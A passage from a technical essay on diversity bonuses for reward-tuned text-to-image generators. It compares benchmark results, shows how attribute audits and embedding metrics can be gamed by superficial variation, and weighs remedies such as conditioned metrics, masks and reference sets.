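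| Layout | two to five objects of one kind | one minus the average overlap of object positions between pictures of one prompt |
| Tone | saturation, contrast or brightness | sum of the standard deviations of those three quantities |

Besides Flow-GRPO, the comparison includes DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators, and SRPO, a different reward-tuning method.

| Training reward and method | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
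|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| HPSv2.1: DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| HPSv2.1: Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| HPSv2.1: SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| HPSv2.1: D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP: DanceGRPO | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP: Flow-GRPO | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
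| HPSv2.1 + CLIP: SRPO | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP: D²-Align | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost variety on every dimension. Flow-GRPO's score fell by 75 per cent for style, 59 per cent for tone and 31 per cent for layout. DanceGRPO also lost proportionally more on style and tone than on layout. This is not the order expected from the two-part model. If surface properties were easy to vary under this reward, their variety should have fallen least.

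HPSv2.1 scores evidently depend strongly on surface properties, which fits the oversaturated colours that Hong and colleagues saw after training on HPS. A generator trained with a diversity bonus on top of this reward might therefore keep the tone fixed and vary something that lowers the reward less, perhaps the objects in the background. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages come from four different formulas, so a loss of 59 per cent on one scale isn't necessarily bigger than a loss of 31 per cent on another. The prompts also requested particular styles and tones. Flow-GRPO's CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.315 to 0.283, so some of the missing style is probably due to failure to follow the prompts.

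When CLIP was added to the reward, face variety and style coverage moved in opposite directions. DanceGRPO's faces were less alike than the original model's, but its style coverage fell by 40 per cent. SRPO's style coverage rose from 0.179 to 0.198 and its tone hardly changed, while its faces became more alike. Of the benchmark's results, SRPO's is the closest to a model keeping its surface variety while its subjects become less varied. However, the changes are small, about 10 per cent each, and the paper gives no range of error for them. With HPSv2.1 alone as the reward, SRPO's faces became more varied and its tone less varied.

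D²-Align scored best among the tuned versions on every dimension. But it raised the HPSv2.1 score only from 0.310 to 0.343, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.367, and a generator that tuning has changed less would normally keep more variety. A further test kept DanceGRPO as the training method and gave it the corrected reward. DanceGRPO's style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205, its layout score from 0.488 to 0.604 and its tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, but its gain in HPSv2.1 shrank from 0.051 to 0.009.

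The correction preserves variety, but it removed most of DanceGRPO's score gain. That may be worthwhile if the gain came mostly from superficial polish. In a study with 100 ordinary prompts, people picked D²-Align's picture as the best of five 48.2 per cent of the time.

None of these runs used a diversity bonus, so the results show which kinds of variety reward tuning removes but not which kinds a bonus restores. Only the layout score compares pictures made from the same prompt. A generator could therefore do well on the other three scores and still produce much the same picture each time it got the same prompt, a weakness they share with the benchmark's user study.

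The layout score can be gamed too. Two pictures with the same three boats in the same places have a similarity of 1. If one of them gains two boats, the similarity drops to 3/5, because the formula divides by the larger number of objects. Drawing the wrong number of objects therefore counts as varied layout. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO often miscounted in the paper's examples, so they may have lost more layout variety than the table shows. Moving unchanged boats around the frame also raises the layout score.

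### Lists that decide the answer

An audit covers only the attributes on its list, as Rassin and colleagues acknowledge, and the list can miss the property that matters. Teotia and colleagues, for example, removed attributes that are hard to judge from a picture, including motion, which might matter to an illustrator who wants running dogs.

The list of attributes also determines how much each one counts in an average. Suppose a language model adds two questions about the eight dogs, one about the time of day and one about the background colour, and both score 1.00. The average rises from 0.46 to 0.64, though the pictures are the same. Reporting each attribute separately avoids this.

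The score also depends on the list of values. Coat colour would score 1.00 instead of 0.67 if its list had only the four colours in the set. Overlapping values inflate the score. Rassin and colleagues checked their lists for synonyms, but their published sample still has both "round" and "circular" among nine shapes for a bin. If GPT-4o called half of a set of identical bins round and the other half circular, their shape would score 0.32. Coarse values lower the score. FLUX.1-dev's rugs at a palace scored 0 because all of them had patterns, and would have scored 0 even if no two patterns were alike.

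A model that looks at the pictures can suggest attributes that a concept's name doesn't bring to mind. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives a vision-language model a grid of pictures that two generators made from the same prompt, and prompts it to list attributes that are more common in one generator's pictures. It then uses CLIP to rank the attributes by how well they separate the two sets. Comparing an original generator with its tuned version this way might turn up "facing the camera" as a difference nobody had thought to check. The developer should then measure that attribute on fresh pictures, because any two small sets will differ in some way by chance.

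### Misread pictures and small sets

An error rate of 10 per cent, roughly how often GPT-4o disagreed with people in the GRADE study, is enough to make a collapsed attribute look slightly varied. Suppose all 100 pictures show a sitting dog and GPT-4o misreads the pose in ten of them. With eight listed poses, the normalised entropy is 0.16 if every error names the same wrong pose and 0.25 if the errors are spread evenly over the other seven. The eight dogs scored 0.18 for pose. At that error rate, there is a 57 per cent chance of at least one mistake in eight pictures, so the one dog labelled as running may have been mislabelled.

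Random errors affect all the generators in a comparison, but errors that depend on the background could be mistaken for the variation an audit is meant to measure. A model might label a dog on a beach as running and a dog on a sofa as lying down, so new backgrounds would be counted as new poses. Teotia and colleagues found a related problem. When they gave the question-answering model the whole prompt, the living room in a picture influenced the score for a metal dining table, so they cut the text down to the object and its attribute. A developer could test directly for errors that depend on the background by running the audit on the background set from the calibration check, where the pose never changes, and seeing whether the pose entropy stays at zero.

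Small sets cause errors in the other direction. A generator that picks each of eight backgrounds equally often should score 1, but in sets of eight pictures it repeats some by chance and scores about 0.75 on average. With 100 pictures the average is about 0.98. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found the same kind of bias in the Vendi Score, which kept rising with sample size up to 20,000 real pictures. Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

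A low score in a small set doesn't prove a collapse. If a generator draws a running dog one time in eight, about a third of its sets of eight won't contain any. Drawing more pictures from the same prompt makes this error less likely. Rassin and colleagues paid about $0.12 to measure one attribute over 100 pictures of one prompt. At that price, measuring four attributes for 40 prompts on three generators would cost about $58, plus the cost of making the pictures.

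### Camera angles and other properties without natural categories

Camera angle, lighting and the size of the dog in the frame vary continuously, so an audit based on lists has to divide them into categories. If the boundary between two camera angle categories is at 45 degrees, views at 44 and 46 degrees count as different, while views at 1 and 44 degrees count as the same. A generator could get credit for two viewpoints by varying the angle slightly around the boundary.

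Measuring the property as a number avoids the boundary but requires choosing a measure of spread. DivGenBench uses the standard deviation for tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, a set of eight pictures with four at each extreme has a standard deviation of 0.50. Eight evenly spaced pictures have a standard deviation of only 0.33, although most people would call that set more varied.

*RA-ClipScore* (2026) keeps a continuous score for each attribute and compares the whole distribution of those scores with that of a reference set of pictures. It also compares attributes in pairs, so it detects unusual combinations, such as a baby with a beard. The method requires someone to collect suitable reference pictures.

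Pairs of attributes also matter when auditing superficial variation, because an audit that measures each attribute separately can't detect how they vary together. Suppose that in eight images of a dog, four show it running on a beach and four sitting in a kitchen. Pose and background each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy is also 1 bit. If each pose appeared twice in each place, each attribute would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but the joint entropy would be 2 bits.

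### When the audit becomes the reward

The average of an attribute audit's scores would be a bad training reward, even though the audit exposes superficial variation. Going from one background to eight raises an average over four attributes by 0.25, the same as going from one pose to eight. In the two-part model, the subject's λ threshold was only about seven times the background's because the encoder gave the subject more weight. An average over attributes gives it no extra weight, so the ratio would be 16, as with DiverseGRPO's cluster bonus.

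Developers could instead base the diversity bonus on the lowest of the four scores. The generator would then get no bonus for new backgrounds while every dog had the same framing. But if all the pictures in a group share one framing, they all get the same bonus, so it gives GRPO nothing to reinforce.

It may be possible to overcome that difficulty. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval, one of the rewards in the GARDO experiments. On 31 of 100 prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the original model failed in all 32 attempts. The tuned model succeeded 93 per cent of the time on those prompts, although none of them was in its training data. Zhang and Liu attribute this to successes on other prompts, which they say taught the model to arrange objects as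 asked. The result concerns correct layouts rather than varied ones, but it shows that training can change composition a great deal when the reward directly depends on it.

In the same study, the original model drew a purple toy when asked for a purple bear. GenEval's detector classified the toy as a "teddy bear", a separate category, and counted every picture as wrong. A version tuned without a KL penalty learned to draw what the detector recognized as a bear, all in one pale style. If a pose detector in an audit reward had a similar quirk, the generator would learn to fit it.

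Measuring structure directly isn't a complete defence. When *DivRL* computed its structural-diversity reward at a fine resolution, training produced high-frequency artefacts. The paper hypothesises that the model raised its score "through high-frequency textures rather than meaningful structural changes", which it calls a form of reward hacking. This is closer to superficial variation than the exploits in T-DIG or DisCo, since a surface property earned a reward meant for structure. However, the paper only guesses at the cause of the artefacts and includes no audit of poses or layouts to support its explanation.

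Listed values can still make a workable reward. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* used categories of perceived race and gender as well as colours. With equal weights and categories that exclude each other, a set of k independent pictures covers on average

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

categories, where q_d is the probability that a picture falls in category d. For k above 1, this is largest when all the categories are equally likely, so the reward favours whichever ones the generator neglects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a measure of how evenly the pictures were spread over the categories, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.22 to 0.36.

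Training used CLIP to judge the categories, and the gains held up under two other evaluators not used in training. This is reasonable evidence that the generator had learned to do more than exploit CLIP's mistakes, unless all three evaluators share them. A developer who trains on an audit would need to hold out attributes as well as an evaluator. If the reward covers pose and background, the evaluation should use a different model and include an attribute the reward leaves out, such as viewpoint.

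## Whether any embedding metric can rule out the gaming

Audits find superficial variation only after training has produced it. Developers would prefer a distance that never rewards it, but there is a short argument that no fixed distance can do this for every user:

1. If a metric ignores a property, such as the background, a generator can't earn a bonus by varying it. But the metric then fails anyone who wants different backgrounds.
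2. If a metric registers the property, a generator can earn a bonus by varying it, even when the user wanted something else.
3. Users differ in which properties they want varied.

I think the argument holds, but it rules out less than it seems to.

### Testing the steps

Khanuja and colleagues found direct support for the claim about users when they showed people pictures for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted them to vary in ethnicity. *CLPIPS* (2026) makes the related criticism that LPIPS puts all similarity on one scale, regardless of whether a user cares about colour, composition, content or style.

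The second step is weaker, because a generator that can earn a bonus by varying backgrounds won't necessarily do so. In the two-part model, varying the subject increases the total reward once λ exceeds 1.14. If the encoder's weight on the background were 0.03 instead of 0.3, varying the background would increase the total reward only when λ exceeded 0.05 / 0.03 ≈ 1.67. At λ = 1.4, the generator would therefore draw different dogs on one background. The metric would still detect changes in the background, but the bonus for them would be too small to offset the loss in quality.

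This protection disappears if a change doesn't reduce quality, because any positive weight on the diversity bonus then means the change increases the total reward. It also disappears if the program standardises distances within a group, as DRIFT does, because small differences can then add as much reward as large ones.

The argument also assumes that each property earns its reward separately, which isn't true of a bonus based on the lowest attribute score, as in the audit example. Such a bonus would suit both the illustrator and someone who wants varied backgrounds, as long as neither minds the extra variety. It wouldn't suit the pet-food company, which wants its dog to stay the same.

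A fixed metric can't serve users who want opposite things. A developer with one known use in mind has a better chance of finding one that works, but has to know how much each kind of variation reduces quality.

### What the diversity axioms prove

A better formula for combining distances might seem to help. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three axioms for any score that depends only on the distances within a set of fixed size:

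- **Monotonicity:** if some distances grow and none shrink, the score rises.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with an item that matches no other item raises the score.
- **Continuity:** the score is a continuous function of the distances, so it never jumps.

None of the 14 existing measures they checked satisfies all three. Mean pairwise distance fails uniqueness. For 16 points in a unit square, putting four copies at each corner gives the highest possible average, 0.91, while a regular grid scores 0.71. A generator trained on mean distance could therefore do best by repeating a few extreme pictures.

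The Vendi Score fails both uniqueness and monotonicity. If two pictures have a similarity of 0 to each other and 0.7 to a third, the set's Vendi Score is 1.93. If the first two become more alike, with a similarity of 0.3, the score rises to 2.07. It rises because the third embedding was almost a mixture of the other two, and it becomes less redundant as they become more alike.

Fixing these defects wouldn't stop a generator from gaming the bonus, because the axioms take the distances as given and don't constrain which properties the encoder registers. Monotonicity even requires the score to rise when the same dog appears on eight backgrounds instead of one, provided the encoder registers the change.

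Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that satisfy all the axioms. One of them, MultiDimVolume, finds the subset of each size with the largest product of pairwise distances, then adds up those products. For four pictures that are all at distance d from one another, it gives

d + d³ + d⁶

This is about 0.33 for four backgrounds (d = 0.3) and 1.16 for four dogs (d = 0.7). With quality losses of 0.05 and 0.8, varying the backgrounds raises the total reward once λ exceeds 0.15, while varying the dogs alone does so only above 0.69. The gap between these thresholds is narrower than under mean distance, but the threshold for backgrounds is still lower.

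Both constructed measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast for large sets. This matters less in training, since a group of eight pictures has only 256 subsets.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider a measure called Energy safe as an optimisation target, although not for comparing arbitrary datasets. In its simplest form, it is minus the average of 1/d, where d is the distance between two images. Four tints at distance 0.02 score −50, four backgrounds score −3.3 and four dogs score −1.4. Moving from tints to backgrounds therefore gains about 47, while moving from backgrounds to dogs gains only 1.9. Optimising Energy alone may lead to a good arrangement, but when the total also includes a quality reward, the generator gains little by going beyond backgrounds.

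The axioms are open to dispute. Uniqueness and continuity together imply that a score doesn't depend on which items have duplicates, and therefore doesn't depend on how evenly a set is divided. The same is true of a simple count of poses. This makes sense if diversity means coverage, as Mironov and Prokhorenkova intend, but many users would prefer an even split.

*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) restates the axioms for points in Euclidean space, which is closer to how programs use embeddings. But the axioms apply only after someone has chosen an encoder.

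### Separating properties without labels

Rewarding differences in pose and background separately requires a way to tell them apart. One might train a program on unlabelled pictures to find a representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one property. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem concerns pictures produced by two or more independent hidden factors. For example, let z₁ control pose and z₂ control background, each following a standard normal distribution. Now define two new factors:

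ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent and normally distributed, and can produce exactly the same collection of pictures. But changing ẑ₁ alone changes both the pose and the background. A program can't determine from the pictures alone which pair of factors is the real one. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) explains that a representation that separates one pair must mix the other.

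The theorem doesn't cover every encoder used in a diversity bonus. CLIP was trained with captions and DreamSim with human judgements, so both had information beyond the pictures. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, also says that learning separate factors may be possible in practice, because real data have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit.

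The theorem rules out a general method that separates pose from background in arbitrary unlabelled data without further assumptions. Even with a perfect separation, someone would still have to specify that the illustrator wants varied poses. The theorem isn't about reward tuning, so it doesn't prove that a tuned generator will exploit its bonus.

### Small changes that move embeddings far

Researchers can often sharply change a neural network's output by altering a picture in ways that people can't see. These alterations, called adversarial perturbations, would be an extreme form of superficial variation under a diversity bonus, since eight pictures could look identical and still have embeddings that are far apart.

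Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, cite several attempts to make perceptual metrics more robust. One tolerates small shifts in position, another (E-LPIPS) uses an ensemble of random transformations, and a third (LipSim) comes with a proof of robustness. Such proofs commonly limit how far an embedding E can move when the pixels change:

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖

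Here L is a fixed constant. For a 512 × 512 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, gives a pixel distance of about 3.5. A new background that alters 70 per cent of the values by 0.3 gives a distance of about 223, so the limit lets the embedding move 64 times as far. Such a guarantee can block invisible changes, but it does almost nothing about new backgrounds.

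Whether a tuned generator would find invisible changes depends partly on how it learns. An attacker typically uses the encoder's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the embedding. GRPO gives the generator only a score, so the generator would have to find a useful pattern by chance and then learn to reproduce it. The risk is higher when training passes the metric's gradient back into the generator, as Wang and colleagues suggest doing with their own metric. The high-frequency artefacts in the *DivRL* experiments are the closest observed case, although their cause is uncertain.

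### Metrics that take the request as input

The invariance argument doesn't apply to a conditioned metric, because what the metric measures changes with the request. Wang and colleagues built TPIPS, the conditioned metric used in T-DIG's reward.

To train it, the researchers generated about 24,000 sets of three pictures from variations of a prompt. Language and vision-language models proposed properties that might differ within each set. For each property, five people picked the odd one out or answered "can't tell", and the researchers dropped properties that at least three people couldn't judge. This produced about a million votes.

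They then fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict the votes. If s₂₃ is the similarity of pictures 2 and 3 on the named property, the predicted probability that picture 1 is the odd one out is

exp(s₂₃/τ) / (exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the model favours the most similar pair. The table shows how often each method agreed with a randomly chosen person on new sets. Chance is 33.3 per cent.

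| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the property | 58.4% |
| TPIPS, best version | about 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

TPIPS is clearly better than a fixed metric at following a request, but it may be farther from perfect than the table suggests, because a metric can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If votes split 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people agree 52 per cent of the time, while a metric that picks the majority answer agrees with 60 per cent of people.

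A second test used pictures from 17 algorithms not represented in the training data, which performed tasks such as editing and drawing an object from a new viewpoint. TPIPS fell 10.0 points short of human agreement, compared with 15.8 for the best alternative. Neither test included pictures from a generator tuned to raise TPIPS distances, and such pictures could be even less like TPIPS's training data.

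TPIPS also can't fully isolate the requested property. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare images by the number of objects, with two ducks as the reference, it scored other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other objects. A generator rewarded for varying the number of ducks could therefore gain some reward by changing what the objects are. T-DIG's exploits show that a conditioned reward still needs other safeguards.

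Using TPIPS to tune a generator's weights also poses a practical problem. T-DIG's language model receives the requested property along with the prompt, but an ordinary generator receives only a prompt such as "a dog". Developers would have to add the property to the generator's input or choose one for each training prompt. Conditioning the metric on "overall" similarity would make it a fixed metric again, with the same problem as before.

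### Masks, trained invariance and single attributes

A developer who cares only about the subject can mask out the background before computing the embedding. If the subject is a dog and the mask is accurate, replacing a beach with a kitchen can raise the diversity bonus only by changing the light on the dog. But the generator can still change the dog's coat, so superficial variation may move from the background to the subject. Training an encoder on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds also makes the embedding less sensitive to the background, but this may not hold for backgrounds unlike those in training.

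The nearest tested example is Borse and colleagues' DisCo, whose diversity reward depends only on cropped faces. With the full method, the share of Flux-Dev's pictures without a repeated face rose from 48.2 to 98.6 per cent. They also replaced the face reward with a measure of clothing similarity and got more varied clothing. Both results show that a narrow reward can change the property it targets.

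However, the evaluation behind those face results used the same face detector and encoder as the reward, so it would share any mistakes they make. The exploits described earlier also show that a crop can stop the generator from gaming the reward through the background but leave other exploits open, such as drawing fewer people.

How the reward combines distances also matters. In a test on FLUX.1-Krea, 80.1 per cent of pictures had no repeated face when the reward was based on the most similar pair of faces, compared with 77.8 per cent for the average similarity and 74.2 per cent for the least similar pair. Borse and colleagues explain that an average can look good even when some near-duplicates remain. The same reasoning could apply to poses, but that would require an encoder that recognises poses as reliably as this one recognises faces.

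### Rewards that compare sets with reference pictures

Instead of paying for as much distance as possible, a reward can ask the generator to match the variety in a set of reference pictures. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with about 50 photographs per ImageNet class. Leaving out a constant, one version of their reward is

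2 × (average similarity between generated and reference pictures) − (average similarity among generated pictures)

The subtracted term rewards variety, while the other term keeps the pictures close to the references. Each picture's share of the reward is how much the total would change without that picture. The similarities come from Inception for ImageNet classes and CLIP for text prompts.

Miao and colleagues report that recall, which measures how much of the real pictures' variety a generator covers, rose from 36.15 to 47.66 at one guidance setting. The same recall figure appears in a separate experiment in the paper, which selected varied pictures without tuning the generator. That may be a copying error, so the size of the gain is uncertain. FID, the distance between generated and real pictures, improved modestly, from 24.49 to 23.42. The paper gives "diverse backgrounds" as an example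 of the added variety. The reward was meant to encourage this if the references had varied backgrounds, but an illustrator might still want new poses.

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used FID as the reward. To avoid generating the tens of thousands of new pictures normally needed to compute FID for each update, they kept a set of 5,000 generated pictures, replaced 50 at a time, and rewarded those 50 according to the FID of the updated set. For a generator called SiT, FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. Tuning the same generator on ImageReward, which scores each picture separately, raised FID to 34.26 and produced strange rainbow patterns.

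The distance also fell from 230.39 to 164.88 when measured with DINOv2, which wasn't used in training. This 28 per cent drop is close to the 30 per cent drop under Inception, the encoder used in training, and is good evidence that the generator didn't merely exploit Inception. But the test didn't examine poses or backgrounds, and both encoders could register the same superficial changes.

A reference set limits how much any property can earn. Suppose that pose and background correspond to two separate directions in the embedding, and that the reference pictures have a standard deviation of 1 along each. If the generated pictures have the same average as the references, FID reduces to

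(σ_pose − 1)² + (σ_background − 1)²

where the σ values are the generator's standard deviations. A fully collapsed generator scores 2. Matching the spread of backgrounds lowers this to 1, but increasing that spread further makes the score worse again. To reach 0, the generator has to vary the pose as well. If a quality reward penalises new poses heavily enough, though, the generator may still stop at 1.

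FID also compares only averages and covariances. If half the pictures lie at +1 along the pose direction and half at −1, their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A whole range of poses can have the same average and standard deviation, so two repeated poses can match it on this measure.

This is harder to apply to open-ended prompts than to ImageNet classes. Even for ImageNet, a set of 5,000 pictures spread evenly over 1,000 classes has only five per class, so the pooled FID checks variety within a class only indirectly. For a text prompt, developers must choose suitable reference pictures, which means deciding which properties should vary.

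### Several encoders and held-out checks

Combining encoders can make it harder to exploit a weakness that only one of them has. But suppose that three encoders weight the background at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the subject at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the bonus uses the smallest of the three distances, varying the background increases the total reward once λ exceeds 0.25, while varying the subject does so only above 1.33. All three encoders register the background change, so requiring agreement between them doesn't remove the incentive.

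Held-out checks can catch a problem that the reward misses if they measure the right thing. In one DisCo run on Flux-Dev without a quality reward, 95.3 per cent of pictures had no repeated face, and the spread of faces across pictures was the best of the five settings tested. HPSv2, which wasn't part of the reward, averaged only 29.3, compared with 31.7 for the untuned generator. A developer who tracked only the faces would have missed that decline. (The run also put more weight on variety across pictures, so the missing quality reward may not be the only cause.)

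For the illustrator, the check has to count poses. The developer must not use it repeatedly to choose between versions, because it would then become another target. The check should also use the same sampler as customers, because Li and colleagues found that gains under the random sampler used for training mostly did not appear under the faster deterministic one.

The remedies differ in what a developer has to supply:

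| Remedy | What the developer needs | How a generator could still game it | Tests on generator weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned metric | the wanted property for each request | through properties the metric can't separate | none in T-DIG, which tunes a prompt writer |
| Subject mask | an accurate cut-out | coat colour or texture | DisCo, using face crops |
| Single-attribute reward | a reliable measure of that attribute | by leaving subjects out | DisCo |
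| Reference set | pictures with the wanted variety | by matching the easiest properties first | Miao and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Several encoders | encoders with different weaknesses | through changes they all register | DreamSim combines several encoders |
| Held-out check | a separate measure of the wanted property | through anything the check leaves out | quality in DisCo; DINOv2 in Li and colleagues |

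When a request names the property that should vary, a conditioned metric with a separate audit looks like the best option. For a narrow product, a reference set or a single-attribute reward may be more practical. It makes sense to combine remedies, because a reference set can limit the total reward for varying backgrounds while an audit checks whether any new poses have appeared.

### When an imperfect metric is still useful

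A diversity bonus can help users even if a generator can game it. In the two-part model at λ = 0.5, the bonus produces one dog on many backgrounds, at a quality loss of 0.05. This benefits anyone who values the new backgrounds at more than 0.05 on the same scale. If one user in ten values them at 1 and the others don't value them at all, the average net benefit is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The illustrator who cares only about poses is worse off by 0.05.

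That calculation assumes that quality scores reflect what users lose and the bonus doesn't displace variety they would otherwise get. A generator tuned without a bonus might keep several poses if training stopped early, so the fair comparison is with a no-bonus version at the same quality. If the bonus version has more backgrounds but fewer poses, it could be worse for most users despite its higher diversity score.

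A metric that a generator can game may still preserve useful structure, as the rare side view of an elephant in the DiverseGRPO run suggests. A cap like DRIFT's can also limit the damage from unusually distant pictures.

An imperfect metric is much harder to justify when developers also use it to judge the result. Suppose one method raises DreamSim distance by 0.3 by varying backgrounds, and another raises it by 0.2 by varying poses. Both might improve on a collapsed generator, but choosing the higher score would give an illustrator who wants varied poses the wrong one. The metric can still be useful in training if developers compare the finished generators on the properties their users want varied.
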